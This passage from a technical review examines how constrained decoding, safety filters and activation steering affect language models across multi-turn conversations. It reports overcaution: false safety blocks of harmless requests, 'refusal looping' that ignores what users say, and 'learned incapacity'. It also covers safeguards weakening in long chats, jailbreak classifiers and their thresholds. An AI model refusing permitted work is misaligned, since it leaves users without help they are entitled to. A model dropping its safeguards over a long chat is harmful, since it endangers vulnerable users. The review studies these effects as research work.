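To correct this, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would then finish a valid string. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first digit would be 0 with probability 1/17 and 1 with probability 16/17. Calculating the chance exactly is impractical for real formats, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it from the parser's state. On average, the corrected probabilities were four to five times closer to the target than those from masking alone, and decoding took at most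 1.25 times as long. They did not measure whether the answers improved.

### When a mask starts a loop

A forced token can also leave the model with no sensible way to continue. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B-Coder write scripts for a video game in a restricted programming language. Their parser guaranteed that any finished script would run without errors, but the model did not finish some scripts.

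In one script, the model wrote a slash, probably to begin a comment. The language has no comments, but the parser accepted the slash as a division sign, and the model then wrote meaningless arithmetic without end. In another, the parser rejected the model's first choice after the word "return", and the model wrote "return true and" instead. The phrase did nothing useful, but the model kept copying it into deeper and deeper layers of the script. Li and colleagues note that penalising recent repetition can help but doesn't remove the cause.

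*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports similar loops in the programming language TypeScript. TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, but the checker used in the study rejected such calls. In one task, an unconstrained run called a function named isPalindrome. In the constrained run, the model wrote "is", but the mask blocked the rest of that name, so the model completed it as isNaN, an existing function with a different purpose. In some runs, it then repeated the same text until it reached the time or token limit.

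### The cost of asking for a format

Software that enforces a format usually also asks for it in the prompt, and the request alone can lower accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the request and the enforcement separately. They tested ten models, six of them open-weight, on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the three reasoning tests, they compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format, both with and without a mask to enforce it.

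The averages for the open-weight models were:

| Condition | Accuracy | Replies in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The six open-weight models, three reasoning tests and four formats give 72 combinations. In 39 of them, the researchers found a statistically significant effect from the request, the mask or both. The request alone had an effect in 36 of the 39, and in the other three the effect appeared only with the mask. They estimate that requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and that enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

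This is strong evidence that masking causes only a small part of the usual loss, but there are some large exceptions. OLMo 3 7B lost an average of 3.5 points without the mask and 6.7 with it. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on maths when the prompt requested XML, but 59.4 when the software also enforced it. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of working out the answer. The researchers suspect that the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

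Three of the four closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing or improved when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it, so the loss is not inevitable.

One likely reason for the loss is that the model often writes less before it answers when asked for a format. Of about 110,000 formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the free answer to the same question, and the typical difference was 162 tokens. When the open-weight models first answered freely and then converted the answer to the format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in two.

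This result suggests another explanation for the gain Reddy and colleagues got from a similar method. They had a model write an unconstrained draft, then put the draft in the context while the model wrote its constrained answer. Average accuracy across six models and four tests rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. They attribute the gain to a higher α, since a draft can make the required tokens more likely. But a draft also lets the model reason before it answers. Asked to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81, the constrained model answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1 rather than *x*. With a draft, it correctly answered 14.

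### Masking and stopping are separate changes

A required format also determines where a reply ends, so comparing free and constrained answers can mix the effect of restricting the content with the effect of where the reply stops. *Repair, Not Improvement*, by a different Lee (2026), separated these effects in a task where a model had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None" if none was suitable. In the first condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it after one line. In the third, the software also restricted that line to the ten tool names and "None".

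The tests used three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. When no tool was suitable, the third condition was clearly less accurate than free answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points. The third condition was more accurate than free answers in all six when a tool was needed.

For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points on requests that no tool suited, and the restriction raised it again by 19.5. A comparison without the middle condition would have shown a loss of only half a point. Much of the restriction's gain came from making answers readable, since 545 of the 698 wrong answers it corrected had contained no readable choice.

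Lee also measured how much probability the restriction removed at the first token. Up to about 48%, the amount removed did not predict any harm, but above that level the harm rose steeply. In terms of α, a distortion of less than about 0.65 nats at that token did no visible harm. Many small distortions in a long reply might therefore do little damage, even though the formula adds them up. But the answers were only one line long, so the test did not cover distortions added up over many tokens.

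### When constraints improve accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Masking divides the probability of each valid answer by the values of α along its path. None of these values is above 1, so no valid answer, including the correct one, becomes less likely.

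Masking never makes the correct answer less likely than it would be in a single unconstrained attempt, but the bias it introduces can make that answer less likely than it would be with repeated attempts. In the five-digit example, if the correct answer is 10110, its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask. Software that discarded invalid strings and retried until it got a valid one would produce 10110 with a probability of 1/17, nearly twice as high.

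The proof also counts a correct answer as wrong if the software cannot extract it from the required format. *The Format Tax* scored replies more leniently, searching the text for the answer if a reply did not parse and using a judge model for maths. A correct answer with a missing bracket could therefore count as wrong in the proof but correct in *The Format Tax*. Under lenient scoring, a mask can lower accuracy by removing replies that are right but badly formatted.

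The two studies largely agree about the drawbacks of requesting a format. Nguyen and colleagues also found differences between reasoning inside JSON and reasoning freely, which they attribute mainly to the prompt. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, combining a format constraint with limits on possible answers consistently improved accuracy.

Most of that gain came from ruling out impossible answers. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of four names, so the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. With the same reasoning text, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 60.7% to 66.1%. Across the letter tasks, ruling out impossible answers raised scores by up to 17.4%. Enforcing only the brackets and field names helped less, especially when a model already followed the format well.

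A shop could use the same idea by permitting only the customer's own order numbers. This would stop the model from outputting a made-up number, though it could still pick the wrong order.

Constraining how a model reasons had mixed results. Forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on maths problems but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a competition test by 6.6%.

The TypeScript checker doesn't meet one of the proof's conditions, because it rejects some correct programs. In tests by Biagiola and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of programming tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it, at the lowest of three levels of randomness. They also tested TOML, a simpler language for configuration files, with a parser that accepted every valid file. With this parser, the constraint improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to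 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from the parser so that it rejected some valid files, correctness fell by up to 97%.

A constraint is most likely to help when it permits every correct answer and excludes many wrong ones. Developers can check the first condition before deployment by running known correct answers through the parser.

### From one reply to the next

The additive formula covers a single reply, and the sum restarts from zero at the next turn. Earlier masking can affect later choices only if the constrained reply stays in the context. This can happen in an agent that stores structured records and reads them back.

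The distortion at each step could even shrink during a conversation. After several replies in JSON, the model is more likely to open the next one with a bracket even without the constraint. If α at that token rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the distortion falls from 3.0 nats to 0.05. But a wrong value from the first reply could remain in every later record, like the wrong count in Serval's ledger. An engineer who monitored only α would see the constraint's effect shrink and miss the error.

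*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing format restrictions across turns. Qwen3-8B had up to five attempts at each of 100 questions. After each failure, it wrote a diagnosis and read it before trying again. In one condition, the diagnosis was free text. In the other, constrained decoding forced the model to choose one of five error types and write a rule for correcting the error.

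Accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the constraint, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.059). Under the constraint, the model blamed formatting in 96 of its first diagnoses, and for 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing".

The result is suggestive, but the constraint may not be the cause. The five error types came with the constraint, so they could have produced the repeated diagnoses. A third condition, with the same error types but no mask, would separate the two effects. The choice of questions also favoured free text, because 55 of the 100 were ones that the free-text version had already solved on a later attempt. Strict marking also made formatting a problem. One question had the expected answer "three centuries", and the environment rejected "Three". The constrained diagnosis gave the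 model the exact wording it needed, while the free-text version repeated its rejected answer.

The video game scripts are evidence that a constraint need not ruin a longer series of outputs. Li and colleagues had the model write up to eight related scripts in a row and included each finished script in later prompts. Constrained decoding produced complete sets more often than unconstrained decoding, despite the endless loops. The published scores cover whole sets, so they do not show whether later scripts were worse than earlier ones.

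### An agent that rewrites its own records

In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) studied how a deployed travel assistant handled structured records over several turns. In one version, the model read a table of flights and wrote out the relevant rows at every turn, using a fixed output structure. In the other, software stored the table, and the model only translated requests such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings. Across 24 conversations, the first version got 45.7% of turns fully correct and the second 92.3%.

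When the model rewrote the rows, a failure at one turn made a failure at the next more likely, and Hoang traced corrupted values from one reply into later ones. But a preregistered test found no sign that failures built up faster than independent errors would. The test had little chance of detecting a faster buildup, because at a failure rate of 54% per turn, independent errors alone would produce at least one failure in 98% of conversations after five turns.

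Table size affected accuracy far more than turn number did. The model answered correctly in 83% of runs with the first five rows of a table, but in only 6% with the first 100. When Hoang varied table size and position in the conversation separately, position had no detectable effect.

Mistakes adding up within a single reply could explain most of this decline. If each row independently has a 3.7% chance of causing a mistake, a five-row table will be fully correct 83% of the time and a 100-row table about 2% of the time. The observed 6% was one run in 18, which is compatible with the 2% estimate. An engineer who saw an agent's accuracy fall as its records grew could easily mistake this effect for damage that builds up from turn to turn.

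Both versions kept their output rules throughout, so the study does not isolate the effect of constrained decoding. No published experiment appears to have switched a format constraint on and off over many turns while keeping the prompt the same, so the claim that the constraint's side effects build up across turns is an inference.

A direct test could use an agent that updates a list of ten stock items over 20 turns and returns the whole list as JSON each time. The researchers would script the user's messages and keep the prompt, the list length and the stopping rule the same across runs. They would run the agent with and without the mask, and in each case the model would read either its own earlier lists or correct ones substituted by the software. When the model reads its own lists, unmasked replies with broken JSON would have to stay in the history unrepaired, because fixing them would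 add another intervention.

At each turn, the researchers would score whether the model had updated its previous list correctly, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals. They would also record repetition and α, which they can calculate without enforcing the format by checking which tokens the parser would have permitted. If the mask lowered accuracy by the same two points at every turn, its effect would not be building up. If the accuracy gap between runs with and without the mask widened only when the model read its own lists, the effect would be building up through the text the model had written. Switching the mask off at turn 10 in some runs would show how much of the gap remains afterwards.

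Developers can already protect records that must stay exact by storing them in ordinary software, as the second version of the travel assistant did, so that the model never has to copy them. That version still misread some requests and selected the wrong rows, but it did not change the values in them. It was also much cheaper for tables of more than 100 rows, where each correct answer cost 1.2 cents, compared with about $2.53 when the model rewrote the rows.

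## Safety filters and refusals that stay in the conversation

A format constraint acts on every token, while a safety filter leaves most replies unchanged. When a filter blocks something harmless, the effect on later turns depends on what the block leaves in the conversation.

### Where a refusal comes from

A user may see a similar apology in three situations. A filter outside the model may stop the request before the model answers, or cut off its reply. The model may write a refusal itself, usually because of its training but sometimes because of steering. Or the application may replace a blocked reply with a stock message and save it in the history as if the model had written it.

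According to Anthropic's developer guide *Streaming refusals*, the company's filter adds no message when it stops a reply, so the developer has to supply one. Two developers using the same filter can end up with different conversation histories if one saves this message and the other deletes it.

Filters can account for a large share of refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts, most of them harmless, to six models. For Claude Opus 5, a filter stopped 794 prompts and the model refused another 790. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks, so all but one of their refusals came from the model.

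### The chance of at least one false block

If a filter wrongly blocks each turn with probability *p*, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the filter flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If every turn carried that risk independently, a 50-turn conversation would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9995^50). An earlier version refused 0.38% of queries, which raises the chance to about 17%. Both per-query rates include correct refusals, so the rates of false blocks in that traffic were lower.

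The newer filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. For example, if the first wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second confirms 1% of those flags, the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

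The filter is as likely to block the first turn as the fiftieth, so earlier turns have no carry-over effect. The risk of at least one block still rises over 50 turns because each turn is another chance to be blocked.

In real conversations, a filter's mistakes at different turns are not independent, because people tend to stay on a subject and filters make more mistakes on some subjects than others. The filter on Opus 5 blocked none of the 300 harmless prompts in one of Jordan's test sets but 17.4% of the 1,319 in another. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter switched the conversation to a weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). The same question later got a normal reply, but a biology student could have run into that mistake at many turns.

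To see how this changes the figure, suppose all the false blocks fall in 1% of conversations. The average rate is still 0.05% per turn, but the rate in those conversations is 5%:

| Over 50 turns | Same rate in all conversations | All false blocks in 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one false block | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Average number of false blocks in those conversations | 1.01 | 2.7 |

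False blocks affect fewer users, but those users get more of them. A user whose conversation is in the sensitive 1% has a 92% chance of at least one false block.

### Blocks that repeat until someone edits the history

Text that triggers a refusal can trigger more if it stays in the conversation history. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a later version of the developer guide, tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole conversation. Otherwise the refusals will continue, probably because the filter rechecks the history with each new message. The carry-over is then close to 1 until someone edits the history. Clearing the whole conversation stops the refusals but also deletes the user's earlier instructions.

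The Claude apps handle many blocks differently. According to Anthropic's support page, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5.2, and a less capable model may answer the ones they block. Users of Fable 5 and 5.1 can turn this switching off, according to an earlier version of the page. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. Switching puts a weaker model's answer in the history instead of an apology, and the stronger model may build on any mistakes in that answer.

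### Does one refusal make another more likely?

Some of the best evidence on refusals that the model writes itself comes from control conditions in Jordan's study. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions that each called for one critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Each model got each question ten times in each condition.

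In the first condition, the question opened the conversation. In another, it followed a factual question about the same type of institution, which the model answered. In a third, it followed an extreme request on a different subject, which the model usually declined. These requests demanded a ranking of every institution of some type and a statement that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. The table shows how often the model gave the opinion:

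| Model | No earlier turn | After an answered question | After an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
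| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

An unrelated refusal earlier in the conversation clearly lowered compliance in five models compared with no earlier turn, raised it in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, and had no clear effect in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. But an ordinary question that the model answered lowered compliance in all nine, by 17.8 points on average.

Once a conversation is under way, it is more useful to compare what follows a refused turn with what follows an answered one. Five models gave the opinion more often after the refusal than after the answer, three gave it less often, and Haiku 4.5 almost never gave it after either. These questions therefore provide little evidence that refusals generally lead to more refusals.

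Jordan points out a flaw in the comparison. The answered question was on the same subject as the final one, but the refused request was not, so the effect of a refusal is mixed with the effect of changing the subject. Separating the two would require a test with an unrelated question that the model answers. Opus 5 also declined the extreme request in only 81% of conversations, so the 19% in which it didn't decline may account for part of its high figure.

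Jordan's second set of requests, taken from public tests, gave the opposite result. Most were for something usable, such as instructions or code, and all were borderline, so the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. An earlier answered question made little difference here, but an earlier refusal in the same category lowered compliance in all five models with at least 20 requests. Compliance was lower after a refusal than after an answered question by between 5.5 points (Haiku 4.5) and 25 points (Gemini 3 Flash). The drop was about 17 points for Opus 5, although it had been more willing to give opinions after a refusal. Each request ran only once per condition, so these figures are rough.

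We can use them to estimate how far refusals might build up. Let *p* be the chance that a model refuses after an answered turn and *q* the chance that it refuses after a refusal, and suppose that only the latest reply matters. If R(t) is the share of conversations with a refusal at turn t, then

R(t+1) = *p* + (*q* − *p*)·R(t)

This is the simple model of accumulation with a carry-over of *q* − *p*, which plateaus at *p* / (1 − *q* + *p*). If a model refuses 5% of requests after an answer (*p*) and 25% after a refusal (*q*), the carry-over is 0.2 and refusals level off at 6.25%. With the same *p*, they would level off at 50% only if *q* were 95%. Feedback of the size Jordan measured would therefore add few refusals, unless several refusals in a row have a much stronger effect than one. Jordan tested the effect of only one earlier turn.

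The study also left out blocked replies, so it does not show what happens when an application saves a stock apology. Jordan cites a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which planted examples of refusals made models less likely to comply with harmful requests. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 apologised for text it had not written. A saved apology may therefore have much the same effect as the model's own refusal. Developers can avoid that risk by showing the apology to the user but keeping it out of the model's input.

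### Refusals in one 86-turn conversation

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) examines refusals in a much longer conversation, a single session of 86 turns. The model readily analysed outside companies and fictional organisations. When the user asked about the model's own provider or its internal policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it could not judge without internal documents. Its descriptions of its own role and limits tended to appear in the same contexts.

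Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness in psychology. Lee means that training may have produced the habit, although the term suggests that the model learned to refuse during the conversation. The refusals varied with the subject, so the model might have refused the same questions at turn 1. Asking them in fresh conversations would have tested this.

The paper also gives a formula in which refusal becomes more likely as "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence". Lee infers both quantities from the conversation and the model's replies, so the formula describes the pattern but cannot explain it. The study covers one user and one session, and its categories were assigned by reading the replies, so it is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. Lee makes no claim about causes or other models.

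### How users respond to repeated refusals

A refusal also affects what the user writes next. Suppose a gardener asks how to poison a wasps' nest and a filter blocks the question. The gardener might drop the subject, rephrase the question or reply angrily, and the filter could rate an angry message about poison as more dangerous than the original question. Several studies from 2026 cover parts of this sequence, but none covers all of it, from the refusal to the user's reply to the filter's next decision.

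In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with replies that included zero, two or four refusals. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 whether there were two or four. Adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.91 with two refusals. With four, the score rose only to 1.41, an increase that chance could explain.

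Refusals did not make participants less satisfied with the other replies. Participants also preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. But the refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety. The researchers had also prepared every reply in advance, so how participants felt could not change the rest of the conversation.

People react more strongly when they rely on a chatbot for support. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including users of chatbots for mental health support and professionals in the field. One user was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. The user no longer felt safe and worried about what would happen to the information. Another felt as if they were losing a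 friend, and a third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Some later accepted the refusal as reasonable.

These reactions could reduce feedback as well as increase it, since a user who leaves or says less gives the filter less to block. The study cannot show how common each reaction is, because its participants volunteered and the refusal scenarios came mostly from negative reports online.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models with simulated users in emotionally or ethically difficult conversations. One recurring problem was "refusal looping", in which the model repeated a refusal and ignored what the user had said in between. For example, when a user argued that a shop had insurance against theft, the model replied twice that it could not encourage illegal behaviour.

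In half of the 2,980 conversations, the simulated user became more confrontational on a fixed schedule. This raised the share of GPT-4o's conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77%. Breakdowns included bad advice and shallow sympathy as well as refusal loops. Because these users escalated regardless of how the model replied, the experiment shows that escalation can lead to breakdowns, but it doesn't show that refusals cause users to escalate.

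### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Long conversations can also cause the opposite failure, in which a model stops refusing requests it should refuse. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade. For example, the model might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

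In September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The following month, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In February 2026, it mentioned new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health in *An update on our mental health-related work*.

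In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further training meant to help the model connect a request with earlier warning signs. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

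The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests. A mistaken note could make the model too cautious in a new conversation, even without the earlier replies in its context. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in user preference in everyday chats, but an average over those chats could miss a rare problem like this.

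Over a long conversation, a model can start refusing fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones without any change in its overall refusal rate. Suppose half of the requests in a test are harmful. If refusals of harmful requests fall from 98% to 90% while refusals of harmless ones rise from 2% to 10%, the overall rate stays at 50%. Researchers therefore need to track refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

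Making a filter more sensitive can reduce missed warning signs but increase false alarms, especially when real danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other messages would make 450 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones per million messages. If every flag led to a refusal, a user with no such thoughts would have about a 22% chance of at least one false refusal over 50 turns, assuming the detector's errors are independent. A milder response, such as mentioning a helpline and continuing the conversation, would do less harm when the flag is wrong.

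## What single-turn tests cannot measure

Engineers can estimate how often a filter blocks harmless messages by sending it messages one at a time. Most evaluations of steering work the same way. The model answers each prompt in a fresh context, so nothing it wrote earlier can affect the answer. In the simple model of accumulation, such a test measures *b*, the side effect that the intervention adds at each turn. It cannot measure the carry-over, *g*, because each conversation has only one turn.

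A single-turn test can therefore rank two interventions in the wrong order. Suppose intervention A adds 3 points of repetition per turn with a carry-over of 0.5, and intervention B adds 1 point with a carry-over of 0.95:

| Intervention | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 20 |

After one turn, B looks three times as good as A. B becomes the worse choice at turn 7, and by turn 20 it causes more than twice as much repetition as A.

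Published data contain only a weak example of such a reversal. In the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, a steering method called RepE initially produced more replies that were both fluent and on concept than PCA did (15% against 9%), but it produced fewer in the last three turns (2% against 4%). The later percentages represent about two replies for RepE and four for PCA, and neither method was usable.

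### How long a test must be

Dividing x(t) by the plateau, b/(1 − g), gives the share of the plateau that a test of *t* turns reveals:

share revealed = 1 − g^t

To reveal 90%, a test needs ln(0.1)/ln(g) turns, rounded up.

| Carry-over g | 1 turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | Turns needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 11 |
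| 0.95 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 45 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 114 |

Researchers can estimate *g* by comparing the two halves of a test, because the deviation grows g^T times as much over the second *T* turns as over the first *T*. For example, suppose repetition rises by 16.1 points in the first ten turns and by another 9.6 in the next ten. The ratio is 0.6, so *g* is about 0.95. Squaring the ratio gives the share of the plateau still to come, which is 36%. If the ratio is 1 or more, there is no sign of a plateau.

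This estimate needs precise measurements when the carry-over is high. With *b* at 2 points, a carry-over of 0.93 gives a plateau of 29 points, while 0.97 gives 67.

A test does not have to reach the plateau if users' conversations end before it. In the Alibaba traffic, 90% of conversations probably ended within about five turns, and at a carry-over of 0.95 those users would see less than a quarter of the eventual damage. A companion app or a coding agent needs a much longer test.

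### What steering evaluations measure

Even for single replies, some common tests overstate how well steering works. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more willing to let people change it. They asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. The model chose "Yes" when the question listed two answers, but without the list it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

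One paper argues that tests of steering should use open-ended prompts, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons between behaviours and include a baseline. For its own test, GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it. The researchers then measured how steering changed the probability of each continuation. Some interventions were weaker than earlier reports had suggested. But because the steered model wrote none of the text itself, the test could not measure how its earlier words would affect its later ones, even within one reply.

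Another of their examples shows why a conversation test needs repeated runs. They steered the model to prefer immediate rewards and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. "Latter" and "immediate" each had a 39% chance of being the next word. Whichever word the model produced would stay in the context, so two runs of the same conversation could soon diverge.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also found that success on multiple-choice questions did not always extend to free text. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. The researchers removed 12 of 288 matched sets of three replies before scoring because at least one reply in each set was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. The scores therefore leave out some of the worst side effects. In a chat, an unfinished reply could have become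 part of the next input.

Other evaluations cover a wide range of side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used 18 datasets to test nine areas of behaviour. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured what happened to everything else. They summarise the unintended changes as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

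If four other scores change by +6, −8, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. Because the changes are squared, an improvement counts as much as an equal loss, so the formula measures how much the scores change, not whether they get worse.

Losses were largest for social behaviours such as flattery, at up to 76%, while reasoning hardly changed. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political answers to the right by up to 25% and another's to the left by up to 28%. Testing only the intended behaviour would not have revealed any of these changes.

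The benchmark's datasets consist of separate prompts, even for behaviour that develops over a conversation, such as "user retention", the habit of prolonging a chat unnecessarily. It does include a test of reasoning over long documents, where steering did little damage. That test measures how a steered model handles length, but the documents do not contain the model's own steered replies.

Siu and colleagues also used a filter that rejected steering settings if they changed the model's next-token probabilities too much after an ordinary prompt. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering. The filter is therefore a useful limit on *b*, but it checks the model's predictions at only one position, before the reply begins.

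*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods using 15 measures. No activation steering method beat prompting at expressing a concept without causing larger side effects overall. The datasets consist of separate prompts, so the comparison could not detect the kind of fading that Xenos and colleagues saw with a system prompt over 20 turns.

They did test what happens when the input changes. On the smaller of their two models, the steered concept was usually about as strong for requests in four other languages as for requests in English. But steering reduced relevance more than it did in English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency for nine. A context full of steered replies is also unfamiliar input, so *b* itself may be larger at turn 10 than at turn 1. If so, a single-turn test underestimates *b* for later turns.

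Nearly all steering evaluations use single-turn prompts, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Exceptions include that paper's own five- and ten-turn tests and a 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues. However, both groups chose their steering strengths based on single replies.

### Designing a test over many turns

Suppose a shop wants to know whether steering its assistant to be friendlier makes it more repetitive over 20 turns. The researchers count repeated four-word sequences within each reply. At turn 12, they compare the reply in the conversation with a reply to the same request in a fresh context, both with and without steering:

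| | In the conversation | In a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9% | 4% |
| Steering | 21% | 6% |

Steering adds 2 points in a fresh context and 12 in the conversation, so 10 of the 12 points depend on the earlier turns. Without the unsteered conversation, the researchers might attribute the whole rise from 6% to 21% to steering, although 5 points of that rise happen anyway. They also need the fresh contexts to tell whether the request at turn 12 itself invites repetitive answers. That request has to make sense on its own, which rules out messages such as "Make that shorter".

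The extra 10 points could still come from damage done by the earlier steered replies, or from steering working worse in any long context. To find out which, the researchers can run some conversations without steering until turn 12 and then switch it on. If the reply at turn 12 shows only 2 extra points, the earlier steered replies caused the rest.

Researchers should also switch steering off partway through some conversations. While steering stays on, a steady deviation of 10 points could mean that each turn adds 10 points and none carries over, or that each turn adds 0.5 points and 95% of the previous turn's deviation carries over. One turn after steering stops, the deviation is zero in the first case and 9.5 points in the second. Researchers have to decide whether to keep or recompute the attention cache when they switch steering off, since altered entries can prolong the effect.

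Researchers need both scripted and free-running conversations. A script gives every version of the model the same user messages, but it prevents the model's replies from affecting what the user says next. Researchers can combine the two by replaying the user's messages from a free-running steered conversation to an unsteered model. If the unsteered model also becomes repetitive, the user's messages are causing some of the repetition.

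The intended effect and quality also need separate scores. Yang and colleagues report an overall score used in several steering studies, which combines concept (*C*), relevance to the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*), each rated from 0 to 2:

overall = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

A reply that scores 1 for fluency and 2 on the other two measures gets 1.5 overall, and so does a reply that scores 1 for the concept and 2 on the others, so the overall score does not show which quality was lower. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes a similar problem in tests of social bias. In fine-tuned models, steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs instead of stereotypes, and the aggregate scores did not show this.

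Conversation tests can easily leave out relevance. Xenos and colleagues stopped scoring it after the first turn because later messages depended on earlier replies. A model that ignored the user and kept describing islands could therefore have scored perfectly on both remaining measures.

Researchers also need to track more side effects than they expect to find. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Steering towards one behaviour sometimes strengthened a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, so it is a poor guide to which side effects can go unmeasured.

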